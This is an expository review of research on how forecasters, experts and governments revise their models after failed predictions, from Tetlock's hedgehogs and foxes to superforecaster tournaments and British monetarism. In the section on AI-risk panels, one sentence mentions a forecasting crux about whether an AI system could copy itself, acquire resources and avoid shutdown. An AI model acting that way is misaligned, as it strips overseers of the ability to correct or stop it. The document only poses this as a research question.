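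Khemlani and Johnson-Laird ran a cleaner test of whether people give up statements that nobody has challenged. They wrote short descriptions, each with three events. Some descriptions suggested a causal chain. In one, David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. Participants then learned that David had not put the book there. Other descriptions listed unrelated events, such as a creak in a closet, a dripping tap and a lawn sprinkler starting.

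In an experiment, 20 people read corrections that each denied one event in a causal chain of three. They accepted the other two events only 18% of the time when the correction denied the first event, but 80% of the time when it denied the last. For unrelated events, acceptance averaged 94%, so the correction had not simply made people distrust the whole description. Results were similar in an experiment with 32 people and in another where 24 people rated how likely each event was.

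Khemlani and Johnson-Laird correctly regard this as more revision than consistency requires, but it can still be sensible. A shelf is less likely to collapse if nobody has put anything on it, so the correction is some evidence against the collapse, even though the description said outright that the shelf collapsed. For a forecaster, the danger is treating an observed later event as though it were only a consequence of the earlier one. If a model predicted that a rate cut would raise lending and that more lending would raise house prices, finding that lending did not rise is no reason to disbelieve the recorded rise in prices.

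Explaining an inconsistency can also make it harder to detect, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found in the five studies reported in *Hidden conflicts*. Forecasters who explain each miss soon after it happens may therefore underestimate how often their model has failed, unless they keep a record of their original forecasts.

### Doubting the source

All of these problems presented the rules as reliable enough to reason from. In an older study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a description they had reason to distrust. It portrayed Tom W., a student with a need for order, a dull and mechanical writing style and little sympathy for other people, and came from psychological tests "of uncertain validity". Participants ranked the subjects Tom might be studying, then learned that he was training to teach disabled children. Fewer than 20% explained the conflict by calling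 the description unreliable.

*Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) repeated the study with 119 people and added two scenarios with the same structure, one about social relations and one about the physical world. The researchers sorted the written explanations by whether people doubted the original report, added an auxiliary hypothesis under which the report and the outcome could both be true, or failed to reconcile the two.

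| Scenario | Doubted the report | Added a hypothesis | Did not reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom W. | 8% | 75% | 7% |
| Social | 42% | 47% | 12% |
| Physical | 60% | 35% | 5% |

The original result held up well for Tom W. For example, one participant suggested that Tom had struggled while growing up and wanted to help other children. The result did not hold for the physical scenario, where most people doubted the report. Across all three scenarios, 37% of explanations involved doubting the report. Forecasters' readiness to invent an extra factor may therefore depend on the subject, and human behaviour gives them many factors to choose from.

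The instructions may also have encouraged participants to invent hypotheses, since they asked for a theory explaining how the report and the outcome were related. In a second experiment, with 29 people, Papakonstantinou and colleagues made the difference in credibility more obvious, for instance by pairing an anonymous blog post with a careful investigation by a respected news outlet. Participants still added a hypothesis in 27% of cases. The share was highest, at 38%, when the first source was weak and the second strong, even though participants could easily have dismissed the first source. The statistical analysis found no effect of credibility, and with so few participants, the differences between conditions could easily be due to chance.

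### Adjusting an old cause or inferring a new one

These puzzles involve a single contradiction stated in words. In conditioning experiments, researchers observe how a learner responds as outcomes arrive one after another. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone followed by an electric shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then comes many times without the shock, the freezing fades, which is called extinction.

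In a simple model of learning, the rat's expectation moves towards each outcome by a fixed fraction of the prediction error:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (outcome − old expectation).

A rat that has learned to fear a tone paired with shocks gradually stops fearing it after hearing the tone many times without shocks. This process, called extinction, can't have erased everything the rat had learned, because the fear often comes back after a few weeks, or when the rat returns to the room where it received the shocks.

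*Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), by Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv, proposes an explanation in which an animal groups its experiences by the hidden, or "latent", causes that might have produced them. If one cause has been producing tones with shocks and the shocks stop, the animal may infer that a different cause is now at work, and learn about that one without changing what it had learned about the first.

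The learner begins with a prior probability for each cause. If an old cause produced n of the N experiences so far, its probability of producing the next one is n / (N + α), while the probability of a new cause is α / (N + α). The larger α is, the more the learner expects new causes. Common causes are therefore likely to recur, but a new one is always possible.

Next, the learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that each cause produced the outcome. A new cause could produce almost any outcome, so it gets the same penalty for flexibility as the step of unknown size in the yearly series. Finally, the learner updates its expectation for each cause according to that cause's probability.

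An invented example shows how the size of the error matters. Suppose one cause has produced all nine outcomes so far, and its outcomes vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A new cause could produce anything from 0 to 20 with equal probability. If α is 1, the probability that the old cause will produce the next outcome is 0.9, and the probability that a new one will is 0.1.

| Next outcome | Error | Probability of a new cause |
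|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 2 | 9% |
| 7 | 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% |

After an outcome of 9, the learner slightly lowers its expectation for the old cause, a form of re-estimation. After an outcome of 6, it leaves that expectation at almost exactly 10 and starts to learn about a new cause. Whether an error counts as large depends on the noise. If the old cause's outcomes had a standard deviation of 3, an outcome of 6 would raise the probability of a new cause to only 9%.

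The same calculation implies that a learner can miss a large change if it comes in small steps. Suppose the outcomes fall from 10 by 0.5 at a time, and the learner moves its expectation halfway to each new outcome. The error never reaches 1, so after eight steps the learner still attributes the outcome, now 6, to the old cause, and it no longer expects that cause to produce outcomes near 10. If outcomes of 10 return, this learner has to relearn them, while the learner that inferred a new cause can go back to its old expectation.

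In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), Gershman and colleagues tested this implication on rats that had learned to fear a tone. Some rats had ordinary extinction, with no more shocks. During extinction, a second group received shocks that became gradually less frequent before stopping, and a third received shocks that became more frequent. Fear later returned after ordinary extinction and after the increasing shocks, but the gradual reduction prevented its return, even though rats in that group had received more shocks than those in ordinary extinction.

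Shiban and colleagues (2015) tried the procedure on 31 people, using pictures of a spider and a scorpion and a blast of air in place of a shock. Gradual extinction reduced the return of fear as measured by how strongly people startled, but made no significant difference to sweating or to people's ratings of how likely the blast was. Those ratings are the measure closest to a forecast, so the experiment gives little support for applying the result to deliberate prediction.

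The theory still usefully describes two kinds of revision. In the first, a forecaster infers a new cause, in effect building a second model and keeping the first in case the old conditions return. This differs from restructuring a model and discarding the old version, and from adding a variable whose effect the forecaster can combine with the others. In the second, a forecaster re-estimates after every small miss and, like the learner in the example, may adjust to a structural break without noticing it.

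### Changing one part at a time

A learner who recognises that a model needs new relations still has to find them, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of variables. With three variables and no causal loops, there are 25 ways to draw arrows from causes to effects. With four variables there are 543, and with five there are 29,281, which is more than anyone compares after each observation.

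In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan, Griffiths and Lagnado (2017) studied how people revise their causal models. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, one plank at a time, while the rest keeps them afloat. Participants investigated small causal systems on a screen by switching components on or off and seeing which others became active. They drew arrows to record what they thought caused what and could revise them after each test, which let the researchers follow how each person's model changed.

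In Bramley and colleagues' model, a learner keeps only one causal structure in mind. After new evidence, the learner reconsiders one possible connection between two components while holding all the others fixed. The learner may leave it unchanged, add it, remove it or reverse its direction, and repeats this process a few times. The learner directly uses only evidence that arrived since the last change, relying on the current structure to summarize everything learned earlier. Across three experiments, this account described people's judgements well, including their tendency to stay close to the structure they had drawn before.

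Local edits save a lot of effort and often lead to a good model eventually, but they can also leave a learner stuck. Suppose the correct structure differs from the learner's by two arrows, and changing either one alone would make the model fit worse. The learner may then keep the wrong structure, even though changing both arrows would fit much better. People in this situation would fail to restructure the model because they never consider the better structure, even if they have no wish to protect the old one.

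People may also fail to consider removing something. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz (2021) asked participants to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. They offered a one-dollar bonus and charged ten cents for each brick added. The best solution was to remove the block, so that the roof rested on the wider base below. Only 41% of participants did so, compared with 61% when the instructions also mentioned that removing bricks was free.

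The reminder did not make removal any cheaper, so some participants had probably overlooked that option. In other experiments, which used coloured-grid puzzles, people were more likely to miss subtractive solutions when they were also doing another task. The researchers also examined suggestions sent to a new university president and found that only 11% involved removing something. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) later found that the tendency to overlook removal varied with age, culture and task.

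None of these tasks involved a failed forecast, but a forecaster with the same habit would think of variables to add to a model before thinking of assumptions to remove. If an old assumption caused the error, the new variable might only offset it for a while. A checklist reminding forecasters to consider which parts of the model to remove would take almost no effort to use, and the Lego result suggests that it might help.

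### Reacting too much or too little

A better model helps only if the forecaster switches to it at the right time. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this timing in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Participants watched a sequence of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a mostly red source. At some point, the source might change permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the proportions in both sources and the probability that the change would occur before any given draw. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the source had changed.

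How much a blue ball should raise the estimated probability of a change depends heavily on how likely a change was and how much the sources differ. Suppose the chance of a change before each draw is 2%, and the source is 60% red before a change and 60% blue after it. A blue ball on the first draw multiplies the odds of a change by 1.5, which raises the probability from 2% to only 3%. If the chance of a change is instead 20%, and the sources are 90% red and 90% blue respectively, the same ball multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability from 20% to 69%.

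Participants did not distinguish enough between such settings. They overreacted when changes were rare and the balls gave weak evidence, and underreacted when changes were common and the balls gave strong evidence. Massey and Wu called this "system neglect", because people paid more attention to the latest signal than to the system that had produced it. In the latent-cause calculation, the same neglect would mean giving too little weight to the noise and to α, which determine how surprising an outcome should be before the learner infers a new cause.

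Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found a similar pattern in a task much closer to forecasting. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, participants predicted the next value of a series that contained both temporary noise and lasting changes of level. The best forecast moves by a fixed fraction of the latest error. If W is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise, that fraction is

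(−W + √(W² + 4W)) / 2.

When a typical lasting change is a tenth as large as the noise, W is 0.01 and the forecaster should correct for about 10% of an error. When the two are equally large, W is 1 and the forecaster should correct for 62%. Participants moved their forecasts too far in stable series and not far enough in unstable ones, and these misjudgements reduced accuracy more in the stable series.

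This makes it hard to say that people are generally too stubborn or too ready to change, because the same person could be either, depending on the series. So advice to "update more" after a surprise will help some forecasters and harm others.

### How far students' puzzles bear on professional forecasting

The experiments on changing series deserve more weight here than those on verbal contradictions. In the snake problem, the experimenter vouches for the survival, so participants can't reasonably treat it as a mistake, whereas forecasters often can, and often should, treat a surprising observation as one. One survivor also refutes a rule that every victim dies, but not a model that gives survival a 5% probability. The puzzles end when the participant gives an explanation, so they can't show whether people who invent causes make better or worse predictions afterwards.

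Even the series experiments leave out much of a professional's work. Massey and Wu told participants how often the source changed and how informative each ball was. An economist has to estimate both from a history that may contain only two or three changes. Professionals also know far more about their subject, which could help them identify the right cause but also gives them more ways to invent a wrong one.

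Studies of working scientists are a useful comparison because scientists face unexpected results in their own field and can run another experiment. In *How Scientists Reason*, Baker (1994) observed a leading immunology laboratory because existing research disagreed about how people respond to unexpected findings. Many experiments had reported that people working on science-like tasks ignored findings that contradicted their hypotheses, while other research showed people concentrating on unexpected ones. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe historical case studies as similarly mixed, with some famous scientists making important discoveries by pursuing surprising results and others ignoring anomalies.

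Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues (2004) recorded how molecular biologists discussed their results at laboratory meetings. When a result contradicted expectations, the scientists usually blamed the experimental method first. They became much more willing to change their theories when the result appeared again in later experiments. This roughly matches the formula for dividing blame when the method is less certain than the theory. But the biologists could repeat an experiment within weeks, while a forecaster who has misjudged an election or a recession may wait years for a comparable test.

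## How far do expert forecasters move after being wrong?

When a political expert's forecast fails, there is no experiment to repeat, and the expert can usually find a reason to keep the theory behind the forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how far experts' confidence moved in such cases and compared that with how far it should have moved. In a project that ran for almost twenty years and led to his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics. After the outcomes were known, he asked the experts what they now believed for some of the forecasts.

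Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes how experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, but they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts. Neither long experience nor forecasting within their own specialism made them more accurate, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that left-right ideology made no significant difference.

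The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and combine them. He sorted the experts with a questionnaire. In the examples the economist John Kay gives, hedgehogs tended to agree that people most often go wrong by giving up good ideas too soon, while foxes said they could usually see how both sides of a conflict might be right. The foxes made more accurate forecasts and changed their minds more after a surprise.

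### Fixing the size of the update in advance

To know how far an expert should move, Tetlock needed three numbers before the outcome: how confident the expert was in their own view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Call these c, p and q. If the outcome then occurs, Bayes' rule fixes the new confidence at

c × p / (c × p + (1 − c) × q).

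The experts supply all three numbers, so the test doesn't depend on Tetlock's opinion of the theory. It measures whether experts stick to what they had said the outcome would mean.

Suppose an expert on Canada in the early 1990s is 70% confident that Quebec's separatist movement is too strong to contain. If that view is right, the expert thinks Quebec has an 80% chance of leaving within ten years. If the rival view is right, and most Quebeckers want a better deal inside Canada, the expert puts the chance at only 20%. Ten years later, Quebec is still part of Canada. That outcome had a 20% probability under the expert's view and an 80% probability under the rival view, so the expert's confidence should fall from 70% to 37%.

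Collins reports that, by Tetlock's calculation, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after an outcome that should have made them less confident. At these average rates, the invented expert would end up at 50% as a fox and 64% as a hedgehog. The difference grows if similar forecasts keep failing.

| Confidence in the expert's own view | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
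|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After one failure | 37% | 50% | 64% |
| After two | 13% | 33% | 57% |
| After three | 4% | 20% | 51% |

After three failures, the hedgehog still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. The fox now thinks it is more likely false, but has moved more slowly than the expert's own estimates implied. The table assumes that the failures are independent and that people move by the same fraction each time, but Tetlock's averages don't establish either assumption.

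Some of the shortfall may also come from exaggerated forecasts rather than stubbornness. Suppose the expert said 80% but really thought Quebec's chance of leaving was 60%, and exaggerated because bold forecasts attract attention. On the expert's view, Quebec then had a 40% chance of staying in Canada, so confidence in that view should fall only to 54%. The hedgehog's drop of six points is now 39% of the correct amount instead of 19%. Hindsight has the same effect, since an expert who wrongly remembers having said 60% will feel obliged to move less. Collins notes that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they had, and that foxes were less prone to this.

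Most experts had not thought about q until Tetlock asked for it. Few brought rival views into their forecasts unprompted, and when giving odds, they almost always assumed that they had understood the situation correctly. The invented expert should have put the overall chance of Quebec leaving at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Someone who forgot the rival view would say 80%, and would also find it hard to learn from the result, because the size of the update depends on what the rival view predicted, as in Dorling's example of the moon.

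### Excuses, and what they do to the model

Tetlock also recorded how experts defended their beliefs when their forecasts failed. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter in a collection on heuristics and biases, he examines how often experts who "get it wrong" use such defences and how well the defences protect their beliefs. He distinguished seven defences, which are worth comparing with the ways of revising a model because they imply quite different changes.

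| Defence | Change to the model |
|---|---|
| The conditions attached to the forecast were never met | None, because the forecast was not tested |
| An outside shock intervened | A variable added after the fact |
| It nearly happened | None, or a small accidental cause added |
| It will still happen, only later | A date or a speed re-estimated |
| Politics is too unpredictable to forecast | None, but all forecasts should become less confident |
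| It was the right mistake to make | None |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | None, because the outcome was noise |

Blaming an outside shock is the clearest example of adding a variable. An expert who predicted that a government would survive can say that it would have done so if a financial crisis abroad had not brought it down. The first defence can also add a variable, if the expert thinks of the condition only afterwards. For example, "sanctions will bring the regime down" becomes "sanctions will bring the regime down unless a neighbour breaks them", which adds the neighbour's conduct to the model.

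The near-miss defense is harder to classify as either adding a variable or changing the structure. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded with more resolute leaders. This adds a cause, the plotters' weakness, but it is too specific to that event to be of much use in the next forecast, so the expert is in effect treating the outcome as noise.

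None of the seven defenses involves changing the model's structure. This is partly a matter of definition, since an expert who concluded that the theory was wrong would not be defending it. But the defenses show how many ways an expert can accept that a forecast failed and still keep every relation in the model.

Some of these defences are sometimes correct. Financial crises can bring down governments that would otherwise have lasted, and, as the earlier calculation of blame showed, it can be rational to keep a core assumption after a single failure.

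The Quebec referendum of October 1995 shows how good a near-miss defence can be. Sovereignty lost by 49.4% to 50.6%. If the expert was 70% confident that separatism was too strong to contain, a margin of about one point might have a probability of 0.1 on that view and 0.05 on the view that most Quebeckers wanted to stay. The expert's confidence should then rise to 82%, although the separatists lost. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also raise it. Tetlock's test counts only whether Quebec left or stayed, so it would record this rise as a failure to update.

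But then the close vote must also count against the people who correctly forecast that Quebec would stay because separatism was weak, since they were nearly wrong. An expert who accepts the near-miss argument in general has to accept it both when it excuses a rival's failed forecast and when it takes credit away from their own correct one. Tetlock could therefore test for a double standard without deciding whether any particular excuse was true. Collins reports that experts commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none of them excused a rival's failed prediction for that reason.

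Tetlock also varied which side the evidence helped in a study using historical evidence. He asked experts to judge the work of an imaginary team of historians in newly opened Kremlin archives, and varied whether the findings agreed with the expert's view of Soviet policy. Experts found more fault with the same methods when the findings were unwelcome. Forecasters can test themselves by asking whether they would accept the excuse they are about to make if it came from someone whose theory they dislike.

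Tetlock also adjusted the scoring to allow for the forecasters' defences. Some claimed to have made the right mistake, arguing, for example, that it is better to overestimate a danger than to miss one. None of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Others said that the questions covered too short a period for the great trends they believed in to become visible. But the hedgehogs believed in incompatible trends, so waiting could prove at most a few of them right.

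The foxes' habit of adding variables also has a drawback, because someone who readily sees how another factor might matter can find every story plausible. In one exercise, Tetlock split the question about Canada into many detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions, and asked for a probability for each. Each forecaster's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' was 2.09. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards did not fix the problem, and the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

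The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. A group can therefore benefit somewhat from members who each refuse to give up a theory, as long as their theories differ.

### Small steps

Tetlock later studied people who could revise a forecast whenever they liked. His team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Bashar al-Assad ceasing to be president of Syria by a certain date. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 515 of these volunteers revised their forecasts on 481 questions.

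The researchers separately measured how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved when they did, and how often they re-entered the same forecast. Someone who says 25%, confirms it, rises to 45% and then falls to 9% has made two revisions, of 20 and 36 points, with an average size of 28. The researchers measured these habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that they weren't using the same questions to measure both.

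Accuracy here means the Brier score, which on a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.292, while those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.432. Re-entering an old forecast was associated with slightly worse scores, even though it took effort.

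The average participant gave two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters working in teams, who had each finished a tournament season in the top 2%, gave about five forecasts and moved by 11 points.

Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should hold back after a surprise. They recalculated everyone's forecasts with each revision made up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts worse, by up to 4%. Larger ones improved them slightly, by 0.3% at best, and 65% of participants would have gained from moving further. The accurate forecasters made small revisions mostly because their first forecasts were already good. The size of a person's revisions was strongly related to the accuracy of their first forecast and much less to the accuracy of their last. By contrast, people who revised often started no better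 than others and improved over time.

An hour of training in starting from base rates and combining several sources made people's revisions 12% smaller on average. The statistical analysis attributed 29% of the training's benefit to these smaller revisions, although the training had not told people to make them. Revisions plausibly shrank because forecasts that start from base rates need less adjustment when news arrives.

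The same paper also compares how much a series of forecasts moves with how much movement its starting point could justify. By this measure, forecasts were too volatile on average, and only people who took small steps moved by an appropriate amount. This is compatible with the finding that people moved slightly too little, since someone may swing back and forth on weak news and still end up short of where the evidence pointed. "Underreaction" is therefore a poor summary of what the forecasters did wrong.

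These findings can be reconciled with Tetlock's earlier result that hedgehogs moved too little, because the two studies measured different things. The earlier study measured how far experts lowered their confidence in a theory after an outcome that, by their own estimates, should have counted heavily against it. The later one tracked forecasters' probabilities for a single event as news, most of it weak, came in. Atanasov and colleagues say their results may not carry over to fields where large shifts are common, such as clinical trials, in which a few announcements hold most of the information. Massey and Wu's experiments, which varied how often the source changed, give a reason to take that warning seriously.

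### One probability, several models

A probability can change while the model behind it stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks a president has a 2% chance of losing office in any given month, which implies a 21.5% chance over the next 12 months. If the president is still in office a month later, the chance for the remaining 11 months is 19.9%. The forecaster should enter a new number every month despite having learned nothing about the president. Many tournament questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, so some of the small, frequent updates that accurate forecasters make are probably of this kind.

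Two forecasters can make the same revision for different reasons. Both may raise their estimate of the chance of Assad's fall from 25% to 45%, one because new sanctions have added to the pressure on the regime, the other after concluding that its survival had always depended on foreign support rather than the army's loyalty. Only the second has changed the structure of the model. If both then read that the foreign support was secure, the second would lower the estimate again, while the first might not. A forecaster who replaced one theory with another that also implied 25% would appear in the data as having confirmed the old forecast.

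Atanasov and colleagues assume that forecasts are a fair proxy for beliefs, since the Brier score rewards people for giving their honest probability. That is reasonable for beliefs about whether an event will happen, but a probability is weak evidence of how the forecaster thinks the event would come about. To learn that, a tournament would have to collect more, such as forecasts conditional on another event or written reasons. Tetlock's older method used rough numbers, but it came closer to measuring experts' models because it made them say what their theory and its rival each implied.

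### Panels on artificial intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has applied these methods to questions that cause much more disagreement than Quebec did. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and most of the rest specialists, spent several months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% probability to human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged during the tournament, even though participants were rewarded for persuasive reasons.

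One explanation was that the two sides had not engaged properly with each other. The institute tested this in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. It asked them to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their opinions most. This resembles Tetlock's method for the experts on world politics, because each side had to say beforehand how an outcome would change its beliefs.

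At the end, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' own numbers, learning the answer would be expected to close the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one point. The two groups were much closer on the probability of a broader class of bad outcomes over a thousand years, at 40% and 30%. They seem to have disagreed less about what AI might eventually do than about how quickly the world changes and who bears the burden of proof. Few events before 2030 could change those core assumptions.

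In 2025, the institute scored some of the shorter-term forecasts from 2022 and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
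| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, together they would multiply the odds in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65. They are far from independent, because the same general advance in AI contributed to all of them, so the right multiplier is much smaller, perhaps not far above that for a single result. It also applies to views about the speed of progress, not about long-term risk. The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they foresaw.

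A superforecaster who had expected the Olympiad result in 2035, the group's median, has to give up that date, but it is less obvious how they should revise their other forecasts. Suppose that in 2022 the same person had also expected AI to do most office work by 2055. Since the Olympiad result came ten years early, they could bring every date forward by ten years, which is an intercept correction and puts office work at 2045. Or they could reason that 13 years of expected progress had taken three, and apply the same speed-up to the remaining milestones, which puts office work at about 2030. They could also leave 2055 alone, having decided that mathematics contests are a poor guide to office work, where instructions are vague and mistakes are expensive. In that case they drop the auxiliary hypothesis that contest results measure progress towards useful work, and so lose their reason for paying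 attention to the next contest result.

All three forecasters have changed their minds about something, but one of them has not moved the date at all. If the median year in a survey moves several years earlier, readers would still need the panel's reasons, or its forecasts for other milestones, to tell whether anyone's model had changed. A forecaster's model can also change while the date stays the same. A sceptic who used to think that machines could not do the work, and now thinks that they can but that firms will be slow to adopt them, may give the same year as before while expecting quite different things to happen before then.

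## What do studies of policy change find after crises and failures?

Governments also act on forecasts, such as that a tax cut will create jobs or that a sea wall will be high enough. Their revisions are easier to observe than an individual forecaster's because tax rates and laws are public. But a law can change because a party won an election, even if no official thinks differently about the problem. Political scientists have therefore tried to establish how deeply a policy changed and whose beliefs or power changed it.

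### Three orders of change in Britain

In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), the political scientist Peter Hall divided a policy into its goals, the instruments that serve them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty in old age, the instrument might be a state pension, and the setting is the amount it pays. A first-order change alters only the settings. A second-order change alters the instruments as well but keeps the goals, and a third-order change alters all three.

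Hall expected third-order changes to come with a new policy paradigm, the set of shared ideas that defines a policy's goals, its instruments and the problems it addresses. He adapted the concept from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions and tested it on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989.

Treasury officials made first-order changes every year, adjusting taxes and spending in light of the last budget's results. Second-order changes were rarer. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced limits on bank lending with a system that relied mainly on interest rates, because its studies suggested that the demand for money was stable. Lending then grew faster than expected, the prime minister, Edward Heath, resisted the interest rate rises the Bank proposed, and the money supply rose by 60% in 1972–73. The government brought back quantitative limits. In 1974, government spending was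 £4.9 billion higher than its plans and announced changes could explain. In 1976 the Treasury began to cap departments' spending in pounds instead of planning it by the volume of goods and services.

The third-order change was the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. Keynesians thought the private economy was unstable and that governments should steady it by adjusting taxes and spending, which could also reduce unemployment. Monetarists thought the private economy was stable if left alone, blamed inflation on excessive growth of the money supply, and believed unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" that depended on the labour market.

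In the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in Britain, where policy had long relied on the Phillips curve, a relation in which one falls as the other rises. Forecasts failed, and so did the policies based on them. In 1973 the government underestimated inflation and agreed to link wages to the cost of living, which drove inflation higher. In 1974 the Treasury misjudged how higher oil prices would affect companies, raised their taxes in March and had to give them emergency relief that autumn. An attempt to lower the pound slightly in 1976 set off a run on the currency, and Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

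Governments first tried to repair the old approach, mainly through incomes policy, which meant negotiating limits on wage rises with the unions. In effect, they kept the Keynesian model and added union bargaining as a further cause of inflation. Unlike adding a variable to a forecasting model, incomes policy undermined part of the old approach's appeal, which was the prospect of managing the economy without interfering in individual wages and prices.

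The Treasury then lost its authority. In 1976 members of parliament forced the government to publish details of the Treasury's economic model, which had been secret. In 1977 the prime minister, James Callaghan, overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank on several important questions. New research institutes opened, and newspapers and City firms began to publish far more economic analysis. Monetarism became the leading alternative, largely because it was the most fully developed. A rival group at Cambridge lost credibility when its predictions about the budget deficit and the balance of payments failed in 1975–76.

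Politicians and journalists brought about Britain's shift to monetarism, while most British economists, including those in government, remained Keynesian. Margaret Thatcher adopted monetarism while in opposition, partly because it justified cuts in public spending that her party already wanted. After winning the 1979 election, she put monetarists on the cabinet's economic committees, appointed one from outside as the Treasury's chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. By 1982, Hall writes, the Treasury and the Bank of England routinely worked in monetarist terms.

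### Where the match with forecasting models fails

Hall's three orders of policy change correspond roughly to three ways of revising a forecasting model. Changing a setting resembles re-estimating the model's parameters, introducing an instrument resembles adding a variable, and changing the paradigm resembles restructuring the model. The third match is the closest, because monetarists and Keynesians disagreed about what causes what.

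However, a forecasting model has no goals, and a government can change its goals without changing its model. Suppose officials believe that the unemployment and inflation rates always add up to 10%. A government that wants to minimise the sum of their squares will aim for 5% of each. If the next government gives the square of inflation four times as much weight, it will aim for 2% inflation and 8% unemployment. By Hall's definition this change in priorities is radical, but officials would still make the same forecast for any given budget.

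Second-order changes are an even looser match. The credit reform of 1971 replaced one instrument with another, but it depended on a new belief about the demand for money, so it changed part of the officials' model. The cash limits of 1976 changed how the Treasury controlled departments and needed no new view of the economy. A researcher has to know what officials expected a policy change to do before classifying it as a model revision, and laws and budgets seldom state those expectations in full.

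Hall also found that first- and second-order changes did not add up to a third-order one. Many adjustments within the Keynesian paradigm left it in place, and the new paradigm came from outside the Treasury. This fits the earlier finding that people who change one connection at a time can get stuck with the wrong structure. Having a replacement ready also mattered. Heath, like Thatcher, had campaigned on cutting taxes and shrinking the state, but he returned to Keynesian policies when unemployment rose. Hall's explanation is that Heath had no other economic theory to fall back on, while Thatcher had one that justified continuing.

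### Beliefs that only a shock should change

The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed from the late 1980s, treats policy as a contest between coalitions. A coalition can include officials, campaigners, companies and researchers who share beliefs and coordinate their work. Its beliefs have three layers. The deep core consists of general values, such as how far to trust markets. The policy core applies those values to one field, such as the belief that factories will reduce pollution only if the law forces them to. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the right size of a fine.

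Coalitions change secondary beliefs fairly readily when evidence contradicts them, much as Lakatos's scientists adjust the protective belt around a theory, but they rarely give up their policy core beliefs. The framework therefore predicts that a policy's core will change only after an external event, an event within the field (such as a scandal), learning, a negotiated agreement, or some combination of these, though none of them guarantees a change. A higher level of government can also impose a change.

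Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 applications of the framework published between 2007 and 2014, after an earlier review had found 80. A companion review, *Policy Change* (2017), examined 148 policy processes described in the 67 articles from that period that dealt with policy change. Study notes on that review, in Knowt's *Policy Change*, give its counts. The articles reported a change in 131 processes and no change in 17. They mentioned external events for 78 of the changes, learning for 73, and several pathways for more than half.

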